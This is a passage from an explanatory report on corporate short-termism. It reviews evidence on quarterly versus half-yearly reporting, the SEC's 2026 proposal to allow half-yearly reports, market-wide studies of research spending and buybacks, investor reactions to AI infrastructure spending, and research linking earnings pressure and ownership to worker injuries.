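| Meets targets to avoid breaking loan conditions | 26.5% | 69.6% |

Private companies were at least as willing as listed ones to cut spending or delay a project, and the small differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Listed companies' reasons mainly concerned investors, while private companies' reasons mainly concerned lenders.

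Respondents answered the question about cuts on the assumption that a company was about to miss a target, so their answers don't measure how often this happens. A listed company faces analysts' forecasts every quarter, while a private one may come close to breaking its loan conditions only in bad years. Listing could therefore lead to more cuts even if private managers are just as willing to make them. The answers are also a poor guide to private companies with little debt, which have fewer loan conditions to meet.

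## Quarterly and half-yearly reporting compared

Listed American companies face a new earnings target every quarter partly because they publish results every quarter. Since the 1950s, regulators have changed the required reporting frequency several times, and each change is a natural experiment on one requirement of being listed. Studies of these changes use companies that were already public, which avoids much of the selection problem. But the results cover only the duty to report, not takeover threats, share-based pay or the other pressures that come with a share price.

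### Which projects a longer reporting period protects

If a company spends $10 million on a project in February and deducts it all from profit immediately, the effect on its next report depends on when the project pays back and how many months the report covers.

| Payback | Profit in the first quarterly report | Profit in the first half-yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million in May | $10 million lower | $2 million higher |
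| $15 million three years later | $10 million lower | $10 million lower |

A manager who worries about her next report has a reason to cancel the first project only if she reports quarterly, but she has the same reason to cancel the second project under either schedule. The SEC, which proposed relaxing the American rule in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), likewise expects reporting frequency to matter less for investments that take five or ten years to pay off. Half-yearly reporting would still give managers fewer deadlines at which to cut spending.

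Frequent reporting may also do some good. In a 2014 theoretical model, Frank Gigler and colleagues showed that frequent reporting can deter managers from starting projects that lose money, because the share price reacts sooner, but can also make short-termism more likely. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, an experiment on investment decisions, found that frequent reporting made decisions modestly more short-termist and didn't reduce the overinvestment that occurred when reports were infrequent. The size of the effect is a poor guide to real companies, though, because people in an experiment aren't risking their careers.

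### American companies between 1950 and 1970

The SEC began requiring half-yearly reports in 1955 and replaced them with quarterly reports in 1970. The half-yearly form required only sales, profit before and after tax and a few other figures, not a detailed balance sheet. Some companies had published interim results voluntarily long before any rule required it, so the new rules changed less for them than for other companies.

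*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) used these transitions to estimate how more frequent reporting affects investment. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in investment at companies that began reporting more often with the change over the same years at companies that did not. For example, if investment fell from 9% to 7% of assets in the first group and from 9% to 8.7% in the second, the method would attribute a fall of 1.7 percentage points to the extra reports. This assumes that, without the extra reports, investment would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

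One estimate is that companies that began reporting more often cut their annual capital investment by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, depending on how investment is defined. The Cato Institute (2020) gives the figure as 1.7% of assets, or 22% of investment.

Kraft and colleagues found that operating efficiency and sales growth declined after the cuts. If the cuts had removed waste, as Jensen would have expected, the companies should have become more efficient. The fall in efficiency is better evidence of harm than the slower sales growth, since a company that invests less will usually grow more slowly even if the canceled projects were bad ones.

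Short-termism would also explain a fall in research spending more easily than it explains this result, because canceling a factory barely raises the current quarter's profit. Terry found no clear fall in capital spending at companies that just met their forecasts. Managers in the 1950s and 1960s may still have worried about the losses a new factory makes before it is running properly.

In *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (2020), Renhui Fu and colleagues study the same period of American history. According to the SEC, they found that companies produced significantly less innovation when they reported more often, and attributed this to short-termism. The 1974 rule on deducting research costs immediately came after that period, so if some companies in the study were still spreading those costs over time, frequent reporting might discourage research more today than it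 did then.

In another study, published in 2012, Fu and colleagues found that companies that reported more often between 1951 and 1973 had a lower cost of equity, meaning that investors accepted a lower return for holding their shares. This makes the fall in investment more surprising, because cheaper capital should have led these companies to invest more. If both findings are right, the pressure from frequent reporting outweighed that benefit.

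All this evidence is more than fifty years old, and the SEC warns that institutional investors, technology and market structure have changed greatly since then. Reporting wasn't purely annual in the early part of the period either, because the SEC required many companies to disclose their sales every quarter from 1946 to 1953.

### Britain's quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014

Britain offers a more recent test. It made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014, though companies still had to report half-yearly. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal studied both changes in a 2017 report for the research arm of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Rajgopal also worked on the survey of finance executives described earlier.

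According to the SEC's summary of the research, the 2007 rule had no statistically significant effect on how much companies invested. It also did not change how far ahead managers looked when making long-term investment decisions. More analysts followed the companies once quarterly reporting became compulsory.

By the end of 2015, after the rule ended, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports. Those that stopped and gave no voluntary quarterly updates lost analyst coverage. Selection may explain part of this loss, because companies that analysts were already dropping had less reason to keep reporting quarterly.

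So few companies stopped quarterly reporting after the 2014 change that it is a poor test of whether less frequent reporting encourages investment. It is much better evidence of what companies do when they can choose. Similarly, when Austria stopped requiring quarterly reports from companies in its main market segment, only a few gave them up entirely, though most left out the detailed notes.

### Why the American and British results may differ

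The British reports contained much less. Companies only had to explain important events and transactions during the period and describe their financial position and performance in general terms. Nallareddy and colleagues found that many gave no sales or earnings figures. Managers have little reason to cancel a project to improve a profit figure they don't have to publish. American companies, by contrast, had to report net income even on the brief half-yearly form of 1955.

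This is the most convincing explanation, and it limits how far the British result applies to American rules. A modern US quarterly report has full financial statements, which an outside accountant reviews, and a discussion by management. That is far closer to the kind of report that could create an earnings target.

Timing may matter too. By 2007 investors had many more ways to learn about a company between reports than in 1955, so an additional report may have changed less. The British rule also took effect just before the financial crisis, when investment swung sharply for other reasons. Those swings would have made a modest effect hard to detect, so a result that is not statistically significant does not rule one out.

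British managers could also have responded in ways that investment figures don't show. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) studied companies in the European Union that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports. After the switch, they found more signs that managers were cutting discretionary spending and overproducing to raise current profit. Making more goods than a company can sell raises reported profit for a while because it spreads fixed costs over more units. Their measure is closer than capital spending to the cuts in research and advertising that executives described in surveys.

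Evidence from Singapore is less worrying. Peter Kajüter and colleagues (2019) compared companies just above and just below the threshold at which quarterly reports became compulsory. They found no sign of short-termist investment near the threshold, but the requirement reduced the value of smaller companies and brought no clear improvement in information. The cost of preparing the reports could explain the lower value even if investment did not change.

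These studies make it plausible that compulsory quarterly profit figures encourage some short-termism, but they don't support applying the 22% estimate to companies today. The American studies examined reports more like current ones than the foreign studies did, but in less modern markets.

### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. President Trump had recommended in September 2025 that the SEC stop requiring quarterly reports (Ho 2026, *Chair Atkins*).

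Companies would choose between quarterly and half-yearly reporting each year by ticking a box on their annual report, and could not switch mid-year. A company going public would make its first choice in its IPO documents. The half-yearly report would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly one, and companies would have the same 40 or 45 days to file it. An outside accountant would still have to review the figures.

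The SEC argues for allowing half-yearly reporting mainly because it would save companies money and give them a choice. It estimates that a company spends $330,000 a year on three quarterly reports and would spend $132,000 on a half-yearly one, a saving of $198,000. To calculate the total saving, it assumes that a fifth of the 5,976 affected companies would switch, but it acknowledges that it can't predict the number. The saving could matter to a small company, but it is far too small to affect a large company's decisions about research.

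Officials conclude that the effects of reporting frequency on companies' decisions are mixed, citing the work of Kraft and Fu on one side and the British and Singaporean studies on the other. They suggest that executives' pay and the profit guidance companies give investors may contribute more to short-termism than the reporting schedule does. This is a fair reading, and the point about pay is consistent with Edmans and colleagues' finding that investment growth slows when chief executives' shares vest.

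SEC chair Paul Atkins told a conference that the market should decide how often companies report, and that half-yearly reporting had caused no significant problems in Britain, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026). But almost all British companies continued to report quarterly at first, so their experience is weak evidence of what happens when companies stop.

The comment period ended on 6 July 2026. The SEC lists the measure as a proposed rule, and there is no sign that it adopted a final version by early December. Listed American companies, including Anthropic, therefore still have to file quarterly reports.

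### The comments for and against

The proposal drew an unusually large response. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page against the change, reports more than 200,000 comments and cites an Ohio State University tracker showing that 99% of them were opposed. A campaign can generate many similar letters, so these figures are better evidence of the proposal's unpopularity than of its likely effects.

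A group of academics who study company disclosures supported the proposal in a letter published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They argued that no theory identifies one reporting frequency that suits every company, and that managers are well placed to weigh the costs and benefits. They relied partly on a 2009 study by Edward Li and K. Ramesh, which examined more than 240,000 periodic filings from 1996 to 2006. About 80% of quarterly reports came after the company had announced its earnings, and share prices barely reacted to those reports.

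The academics accept that quarterly reports have other uses, such as letting investors compare companies in a standard format, and that one company's report helps investors judge its competitors. A company may ignore this last benefit when it chooses how often to report. The academics would keep the existing rules on announcing important events promptly and sharing information fairly, and they want companies to disclose whether an accountant has reviewed any voluntary quarterly figures.

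The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include public pension funds and other asset owners, opposed the change. Its letter cites academic critics, including Rajgopal, who objects that voluntary earnings announcements lack the independent review, standard format and machine-readable data of a quarterly report. He expects accounting problems to surface later and to be larger when they do. The council also quotes a group called the Shadow SEC, which complains that officials barely considered whether less frequent reporting would lead to more fraud.

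Rajgopal adds that quarterly reports carry stricter legal liability. The SEC notes, however, that the financial statements in a quarterly report are exempt from the liability provision he cites, so this advantage is smaller than it sounds. His other objections are stronger and fit his research on Britain, where quarterly reporting did not visibly harm investment and companies that stopped reporting quarterly were followed by fewer analysts.

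The council also argues that less frequent reports would make investors focus more on short-term share price movements, because they would spend more effort guessing how a company was doing. This is possible, but the council offers no direct evidence that such guessing would lead managers to cut good projects. Most of the disagreement is about what investors would lose, and much less is about whether companies would invest more.

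### If companies keep announcing quarterly earnings

Under the proposal, companies could still announce quarterly earnings. American companies currently issue an earnings announcement with about three-quarters of their quarterly and annual reports (92% for larger companies and 56% for smaller ones). According to an analysis of the proposal published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), many companies that switch to half-yearly reporting will probably keep releasing important financial information every quarter, at least initially.

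In that case most of the pressure would remain. Analysts could still forecast quarterly profit, and managers would still have a reason to cut research to meet the forecast. Li and Ramesh's findings support this, because they show that share prices react to the announcement and barely to the report that follows. The company would save some accounting and legal costs, but its managers would still face four earnings announcements each year.

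Dropping the formal quarterly report might lead some managers to meet targets by adjusting the accounts more and cutting research less. An accountant must currently review the figures in every quarterly report, which makes such adjustments harder. This shift would protect useful projects but make the figures less reliable. No study has tested whether it would happen.

A company that stopped announcing quarterly earnings altogether would probably feel less pressure. If the British experience is a guide, it would also attract fewer analysts, and that might help its research. The SEC cites a 2013 study by Jie He and Xuan Tian, which found that companies with more analysts produced fewer patents and that those patents had less impact. But losing analysts can make shares harder to trade and capital more expensive.

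A company takes a risk if it stops quarterly reporting while others continue. The SEC cites research which found that companies' share prices fell when they announced they would stop giving earnings guidance. Those companies had tended to perform poorly beforehand, so investors had some reason to take silence as bad news. A well-run company could find it hard to convince investors that it was stopping for a better reason. Making quarterly reporting optional leaves each company with this problem, whereas a ban on quarterly announcements would remove it but leave investors less informed.

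Investors may also have short horizons for reasons that company reports do not affect. In the Fuqua School of Business interview *More Frequent Reports Hurt Firms, Shareholders*, Vashishtha discusses a related study he carried out with Venkatachalam and Vikas Agarwal. They found that fund managers became more short-termist when they had to disclose their own investments more often. Half-yearly company reports would not change those fund managers' disclosure duties.

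Lenders often require quarterly figures by contract, and banks that sell a company's new shares or bonds usually want recent figures that an accountant has reviewed. Companies that frequently raise money therefore have the strongest reasons to keep reporting quarterly. An AI developer that still needed a lot of outside capital after listing would find it hard to stop, even if the SEC adopted the rule.

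## Whether short-termism shows in the market as a whole

Most of the evidence so far compares one company with another, or a company with itself at a different time. Some sceptics look at the whole economy instead. They argue that if the stock market had pushed managers to give up good investments for forty years, the damage would by now be visible in national figures for profits, research and investment.

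### Profits and buyout gains

In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan looked for two effects that widespread short-termism should have had, and found little evidence of either. If American companies had passed up good projects in the 1980s, they should have earned less in later decades, but their profits were unusually high when he wrote. Buyout funds should also have found it easy to profit by buying listed companies that were turning down good projects, taking them private, funding the projects and reselling the companies.

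These tests can detect only severe short-termism. In the example of Stein's model, the company was worth $194 million instead of $200 million, and its profits were 3% lower than they could have been. Larger changes in profits, such as those caused by weaker competition, would hide a shortfall of that size across the economy. The Economist's *Corporate short-termism is a frustratingly slippery idea* (2017), though sceptical, suggests that rising concentration in most industries may explain the high profits. The Adam Smith Institute's *Short termism n*, from a free-market think tank, also doubts Kaplan's argument from profits, though it is sympathetic to his wider case.

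A buyout fund could gain at most $6 million by fixing this company, and it would usually have to pay well above the market price to get control.

### Research spending and the price of distant profits

Harvard law professor Mark Roe looked at a wider range of figures in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018). He accepts that two supposed causes of short-termism have grown. Investors on the New York Stock Exchange held a share for about three years on average in 1980, but about one year by 2000. Campaigns by activist investors, who buy a stake in a company and press it to change course, rose from almost none in the early 1990s to about 300 a year. Yet American research spending rose as a share of national income between 1977 and 2016, even though the federal government's share of the funding shrank. By 2015 businesses funded 69% of the total.

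Spending on buildings and equipment did fall as a share of national income in the United States, so Roe checked whether it had fallen less in countries that depend less on stock markets. It had not, and since the 1970s it had fallen faster than in the United States in 21 of the 23 other countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations, in 1990. The comparison is crude, because the figures cover investment by governments and private companies as well as listed ones, and because Japan started from a much higher level. But it counts against blaming the stock market for the American decline.

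Roe's other evidence is the value investors put on companies whose profits lie far in the future. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Facebook, the five most valuable American companies in 2018, earned $101 billion in 2017, and he put their combined market value at 35 times that. (The later share prices in his table imply about 41 times.) If investors require a return of 8% a year, a company whose profits will never grow is worth 12.5 times its earnings. On that assumption, almost two-thirds of what investors paid for these five companies was for future growth. The Economist calculated in 2017 that profits at least a decade away accounted for about 75% of Amazon's $400 billion value.

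In *Case Still Out on Whether Corporate Short-Termism Is a Problem* (2017), Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, adds a test based on share returns. If investors cared too much about the near term, they would overpay for companies that generate a lot of cash now, and shares in those companies would then do badly. Historically, those shares have had the highest returns. However, the high returns could also compensate investors for a risk that these companies have in common.

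Some market-wide research does not support the sceptics. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented?* cites studies from 1993 and 2014 that suggest investors' horizons have been shrinking. It also cites a 1995 survey, co-written by Summers, in which companies demanded higher returns from projects than their cost of capital justified.

The high valuations are good evidence against the claim that investors ignore profits beyond the next quarter, but much weaker evidence against Stein's model, in which investors are not fooled on average. A company can trade at 35 times its earnings while its managers cancel good projects, though its shares would be worth somewhat more if the managers stopped.

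The rise in research spending has a similar weakness as evidence. Suppose spending would have grown from 1.2% to 2% of national income without market pressure, but grew only to 1.8%. The national figures would show a large increase, even though spending was a tenth lower than it would have been. Roe replies that if trading and activism reduce research, large increases in both should have made it fall, unless something else was pushing it up. Something else probably was, because software and drug companies, which do a lot of research, make up a bigger part of the economy than they did in 1977.

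### Where the money from buybacks goes

Critics of short-termism often point to the money that large companies return to shareholders. Between 2007 and 2016, companies in the S&P 500 spent $4.2 trillion on buybacks and $2.8 trillion on dividends, together 96% of their profits. *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (Fried and Wang, 2017) argues that this figure is misleading because companies also raise money from shareholders by issuing new shares.

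| Payments to shareholders, 2007 to 2016 | Amount | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies, before counting new shares | $7.0 trillion | 96% |
| S&P 500 companies, minus new shares | $3.7 trillion | 50% |
| All listed companies, minus new shares | $3.3 trillion | 41% |
| All listed companies, minus new shares, with research added back to profits | $3.3 trillion | 33% |

Companies issue many of the new shares to employees instead of selling them for cash. If a company pays an employee with a $100 share and she sells it to an investor, the result is the same as if the company had sold the share itself and paid her $100 in cash. Listed companies issued about $2.3 trillion of shares to employees, more than the $1.6 trillion they sold for cash.

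The last row of the table adds research spending back to profit. Profit is what remains after paying for research, so a company could pay out all of its profit and still run a large laboratory.

Money that leaves one company can also pay for investment at another. Listed companies outside the S&P 500, which are younger on average, took in $407 billion more from shareholders than they paid out. Some of the remaining money probably went to private companies, since venture and buyout funds were raising more than $200 billion a year by the time Fried and Wang finished the study. Listed companies didn't seem short of money. Their cash holdings grew from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion, and their research spending reached a record share of revenue. Fried and Wang (2020) found a similar pattern in the European Union.

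Some of these offsets are less useful for investment than they appear. Listed companies issued about $930 billion of shares to buy other companies. Those shares went to the owners of existing businesses, so they did not necessarily pay for anything new.

Roe goes further, saying that $3.75 trillion of borrowing more than replaced the money that left. Fried and Wang roughly estimate net borrowing, after interest, at $1.1 trillion, about a third of net payouts. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to make Roe's claim of no net outflow doubtful.

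Fried and Wang still refute the claim that payouts have left listed companies short of cash, though they don't claim to show that no company pays out too much. Their evidence also doesn't conflict with the studies of earnings targets, because managers who cut research to report a higher profit may have plenty of cash. Roe notes that critics could instead blame the stock market for companies' failure to invest the cash they hold.

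### McKinsey's index of long-term companies

The best-known evidence that patience pays comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. Barton, Manyika and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Short-Termism*, sorted about 600 listed American companies into long-term and short-term groups. According to The Economist's summary, they counted five habits as signs of short-termism:

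- investing relatively little
- cutting costs to raise profit margins
- buying back a lot of shares
- recording sales before customers had paid
- hitting quarterly profit forecasts

By this measure, 73% of the companies were short-termist. The profits of the other 27% grew 36% more between 2001 and 2014. Fortune's *Long-Term Thinking Is Best, New Study Shows* (2017) reports that these long-term companies also created about 11,000 more jobs each on average, and that the stock market would have gained over $1 trillion in value if every company had done as well as they did.

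Summers was open to the conclusion. He had co-chaired a 2015 commission whose report called for markets to work for the long term, and he thought the index's method reasonable. But he judged the case "not proven". He pointed out that good golfers have long swings, but a poor golfer who copied them would mishit the ball and might hurt his back. Similarly, companies with good ideas and capable managers can invest heavily and ignore quarterly forecasts. A mediocre company that copied them might only waste its money.

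The way McKinsey defined the groups makes this problem worse. Suppose two equally patient managers run companies in the same industry. One sells a product customers increasingly want, so she builds new plants. The other sells a product that is going out of date, so he cuts costs and returns spare cash to shareholders. The index would tend to label her long-term and him short-term, and her company would grow faster, although both made the right decision. McKinsey compared companies within industries, which removes differences between, say, software and steel, but not differences between two companies like these.

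The Economist gives the real example of IBM, whose sales had fallen back to their 1997 level by 2017. Over that period it had halved its investment, halved its share count through buybacks and raised its profit margins. These choices may have caused its decline, or they may have been a sensible response to competition from newer technology companies. The five habits would appear in either case. According to Fortune, Dominic Barton, one of the people behind the index, conceded that McKinsey could not fully separate cause from effect.

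McKinsey's index would be more persuasive if something unrelated to a company's prospects had made some companies more patient than others. Edmans and colleagues used such a factor, the dates when executives' shares vest, and found much smaller effects than McKinsey did.

### What national figures can and cannot settle

Roe's national figures rule out the most alarming claims, such as that the stock market is crippling American research or that investors refuse to pay for profits ten years away. They cannot rule out a moderate effect. Terry estimates that pressure to meet earnings targets lowers annual growth by 0.047 percentage points, which would be impossible to see in national statistics because recessions and interest rates move them by far more.

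The sceptics are also asking about the economy as a whole, not about how listing affects a company. Roe (2022) argues in *Stock Market Short-Termism* that a finding about one group of companies need not hold for the whole economy. If listed companies neglect some kind of research, venture-backed companies can profit by doing it. This is a good reason for a government not to worry about total research spending, but it does not reassure someone who cares about what one particular company does, because another company's research will not make up for work that this one has cancelled.

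The total also hides differences between kinds of spending. In *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023) start from the idea that managers invest too little when share prices only partly reflect the value of their projects. This problem should be worst when a project pays off at a time investors know little about. They found that companies with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved, and that the same was true of short-term projects and short-term information. So investors could pay a high price for Amazon's future growth, which they can judge from its rising sales, while placing little value on another company's distant benefits because they see no similar evidence of them.

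Some spending may never pay the company back. Roe distinguishes short-termism, which hurts a company's own long-term shareholders, from decisions that benefit shareholders but harm workers, customers or the environment. A company may profit from polluting for decades, so a longer horizon would not make it stop. His book *Missing the Target* argues that corporate selfishness explains many of the problems people blame on short horizons. Figures on research, buybacks and share prices cannot measure this kind of harm, because most of it falls outside the company.

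### Investors' reactions to AI spending

Large technology companies' spending on data centres and chips is a current test of investors' patience. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five of them were set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. That is more than S&P 500 companies together paid to shareholders in an average year of Fried and Wang's study. Investors who cared only about the next quarter would be unlikely to have allowed this much spending.

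But investors have become less willing to accept heavy spending on AI. In October 2025, Meta's shares fell about 11% in a day after it raised its spending plans, though Alphabet's rose after it did the same. In October 2026, Meta reported profits above forecasts and again raised its spending outlook, and its shares were down 3% early the next day (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*). By the end of that month, fears about AI spending had helped to take $1 trillion off the value of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index.

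Meta's shares fell even though it beat its earnings target, so investors were evidently looking at more than reported profit. Spending on chips, like spending on buildings, reduces cash immediately but profit only gradually. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) notes that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left from its business after capital spending, had turned negative.

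It is too early to know whether the investors who sold were short-sighted or sensible, because that depends on the profits the data centres eventually earn. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI in the results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which supports the spending. But American oil producers also had eager customers before their drilling boom ended in poor returns.

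The companies' response is clearer. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep investing. Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes and can more easily ignore a falling share price. Microsoft and Amazon lack this protection but did not back down either. Their managers may give in later, just as oil producers became cautious only after prices had collapsed.

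Data centres are also the kind of visible investment that Stein thought managers least likely to cut. Companies announce their data-centre budgets in advance, and investors can compare those budgets with sales of AI services. Investors' reaction to this spending is therefore a poor guide to how the market treats work that outsiders can't easily observe. A company that wants to reassure investors about its cash without cutting its data centres may look for savings in that less visible work.

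## Worker injuries, pollution and product testing

Companies seldom track what they spend on preventing accidents, and much of it goes on training, supervision and maintenance, which reduce profit immediately. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) notes that the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors, because serious accidents are rare. A manager who cuts this spending will usually see higher profits and no accident, at least for a while.

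BP's refinery in Texas City exploded in 2005, killing 15 workers and injuring about 180. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) reports that managers under intense pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. Investigators concluded that the old valve's failure contributed to the accident. BP is a listed company, but a private owner short of money might also have kept the old valve.

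### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied whether pressure to meet earnings targets makes workplaces more dangerous. They used injuries that employers reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, between 2002 and 2011. Their sample had over 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces belonging to 868 parent companies, and excluded financial and regulated businesses.

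Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by up to two cents a share with companies that missed them or beat them by more. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in the first group and 3.69 in the second. After adjustment for other differences, the first group's rate was 5% to 15% higher. Caskey and Ozel give about 12% as the main figure in their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

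Among companies that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending was unusually low and where each employee produced more. This suggests that managers cut spending on safety and that employees worked faster or longer. The spending evidence is indirect because company accounts do not report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel used discretionary spending, a broad category that also includes things like advertising.

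The link between injuries and just meeting a profit forecast was weaker where injuries cost the company more, either because the state had expensive injury insurance or because the company depended on government contracts, which it could lose over a poor safety record. It was also weaker in highly unionized industries. These differences would be expected if managers weigh the cost of an injury against the benefit of meeting a target. A rush of orders could also explain the overall link, since it might tire workers while lifting profit just enough to meet the forecast, but it would not obviously explain these differences.

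Analysts' attention may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that injury rates were lower at companies followed by more analysts, and that managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. The two studies' findings are compatible if analysts' questions encourage safety in general but their forecasts discourage it when a company is about to miss one. Neither study compares listed companies with private ones.

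### Coal mines that changed owners

That comparison is possible for American coal mines because the federal mine safety regulator collects the same records from every mine, whoever owns it. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) used these records to study 4,257 mines with 1,411 ultimate owners, including 68 owners that were listed at some point. They looked at what happened when a listed company bought a mine or a mine's owner went public. Comparing each mine with itself over time controls for permanent differences in geology and size.

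After a mine came under the ownership of a publicly traded company, inspectors found nearly 57% more violations they considered unlikely to cause an accident, but no increase in those they considered likely to cause one. Deaths, however, rose about fourfold relative to the sample average. Coal output per hour of work rose by 13.2%. Gilje and Wittry estimate that this added about $3.2 million a year to the average mine's profit, assuming wages and hours stayed the same.

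The mines with the largest productivity gains also had the largest increases in violations. This suggests that listed owners got some of the extra output by accepting risks that seldom led to an accident. But deaths are rare and few of the owners were ever listed, so the fourfold figure for deaths is much less certain than the rise in violations.

The timing fits Stein's account of short-termism. The changes in safety and productivity occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. Unlike a private owner who runs the company, shareholders in a listed company find it hard to tell whether low profits come from low prices or bad management, so its managers have more reason to push for output.

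Local ties also seem to matter. Listing made a difference only at mines near the company's headquarters, where private owners and managers were more likely to live among the miners. When the regulator moved its inspection offices farther from some mines, violations and productivity rose at mines with listed owners but not at privately owned ones. Some private owners therefore seem to have cared about safety for reasons other than profit or fear of inspectors, reasons a distant private investor might not share.

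Owners don't sell mines at random, and a mine bought by a listed company probably also gets a larger parent with different methods. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that safety was already getting worse before ownership changed, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't separate the effect of listing from that of joining a bigger company. A 2022 version of their paper describes the results more cautiously and no longer uses the word "dramatically" for the deterioration in safety.

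Listing may also improve safety if it forces companies to publish their safety records. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, requires companies that file accounts with the SEC to include their mines' safety records. Gilje and Wittry cite a 2017 study by Hans Christensen and colleagues, which found that these companies' mines became safer and less productive after the rule took effect. Gilje and Wittry still find more risk-taking under public ownership overall, so disclosure does not seem to have removed the difference.

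### Injuries after a buyout

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw studied the opposite change, in which buyout funds took listed companies private. Their main sample covers 395 workplaces at 114 companies bought between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that no buyout fund had acquired, and compared injury rates in the four years before and after the buyout.

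After a buyout, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the comparison workplaces, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate. An average-sized workplace, with 448 employees, would have about three or four fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted through at least the fourth. Injuries serious enough to require time off, lighter duties or a transfer fell by 7% to 13%.

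Companies report their own injuries, so new owners could have lowered the figures by discouraging reports. Cohn and colleagues therefore checked OSHA's surprise inspections, where an inspector decides whether there is a violation. Inspectors became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation, which suggests that the workplaces did become safer.

It is less clear that leaving the stock market was the reason. Injuries fell more at companies that had been followed by many analysts or held by investors who traded often, which would make sense if market pressure had been making them dangerous. But companies with many analysts are usually large, and buyout funds may change large companies differently from small ones. The result is also somewhat at odds with the finding that analyst coverage is associated with fewer injuries.

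Buyouts of companies that were already private are a useful comparison because they change the owner without removing a listing. Cohn and colleagues found no change in injuries after these buyouts. The difference from buyouts of listed companies was statistically significant, though in some versions of the analysis only at the looser 10% threshold. The private group had only 108 workplaces, and the two kinds of company may have differed in other ways. Cohn and colleagues linked the improvement more firmly to relief from market pressure in their 2018 draft, but they call such conclusions speculative in the 2020 version.

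Interviews with executives support both explanations, relief from market pressure and better management. A former executive at a buyout firm said the firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while it invested in later growth, and that a listed company did not "have that luxury." But others said new owners collected more data and supervised operations more closely, which a listed company could also do.

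Buyout funds may also improve safety because they plan to sell, and buyers examine a company closely before they invest. Consistent with this, companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to leave the fund's ownership through an IPO. Alternatively, the best-run companies may have become both safer and easier to list.

### When money runs short

Buyouts usually add to a company's debt, which can make its workplaces less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. They used data on listed companies from 2002 to 2009 and compared each workplace with itself over time.

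Bad management could raise both a company's debt and its injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three outside events that changed how much cash some companies had. A temporary tax break in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 cut off funds, and large swings in oil prices helped some companies and hurt others. Across these events, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by about 8% to 12%.

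The three events affected largely different companies, so any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern three times. This is fairly convincing evidence that a shortage of cash can make workplaces more dangerous. Since all the companies were listed, the study does not show that private companies are less safe. It identifies a danger for any company that depends on lenders or investors, and a listing could reduce that danger by making money easier to raise.

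However, higher demand and extra cash can have opposite effects on safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, a study of American metal mines, found that injuries rose when metal prices rose, because the production lost by stopping to make a mine safer was then worth more. Changes that gave mines more cash without raising the value of extra output reduced injuries. So a company can have plenty of money and still neglect safety if every delay loses it sales.

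Neglecting safety may also be bad for shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies' market value was 6.1% lower when injury rates were one standard deviation higher. Injuries stop production, lead to lawsuits and make recruiting harder, although poor management could explain both the injuries and the low value. Cutting prevention that would have saved the company more than it cost is short-termism. But a patient, selfish owner might also cut prevention if most of the loss from injuries falls on workers.

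### Deaths in nursing homes

That distinction matters more when customers cannot easily judge quality. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines American nursing homes bought by private equity funds, which include buyout funds. The data cover about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Funds bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The researchers followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and counted deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it.

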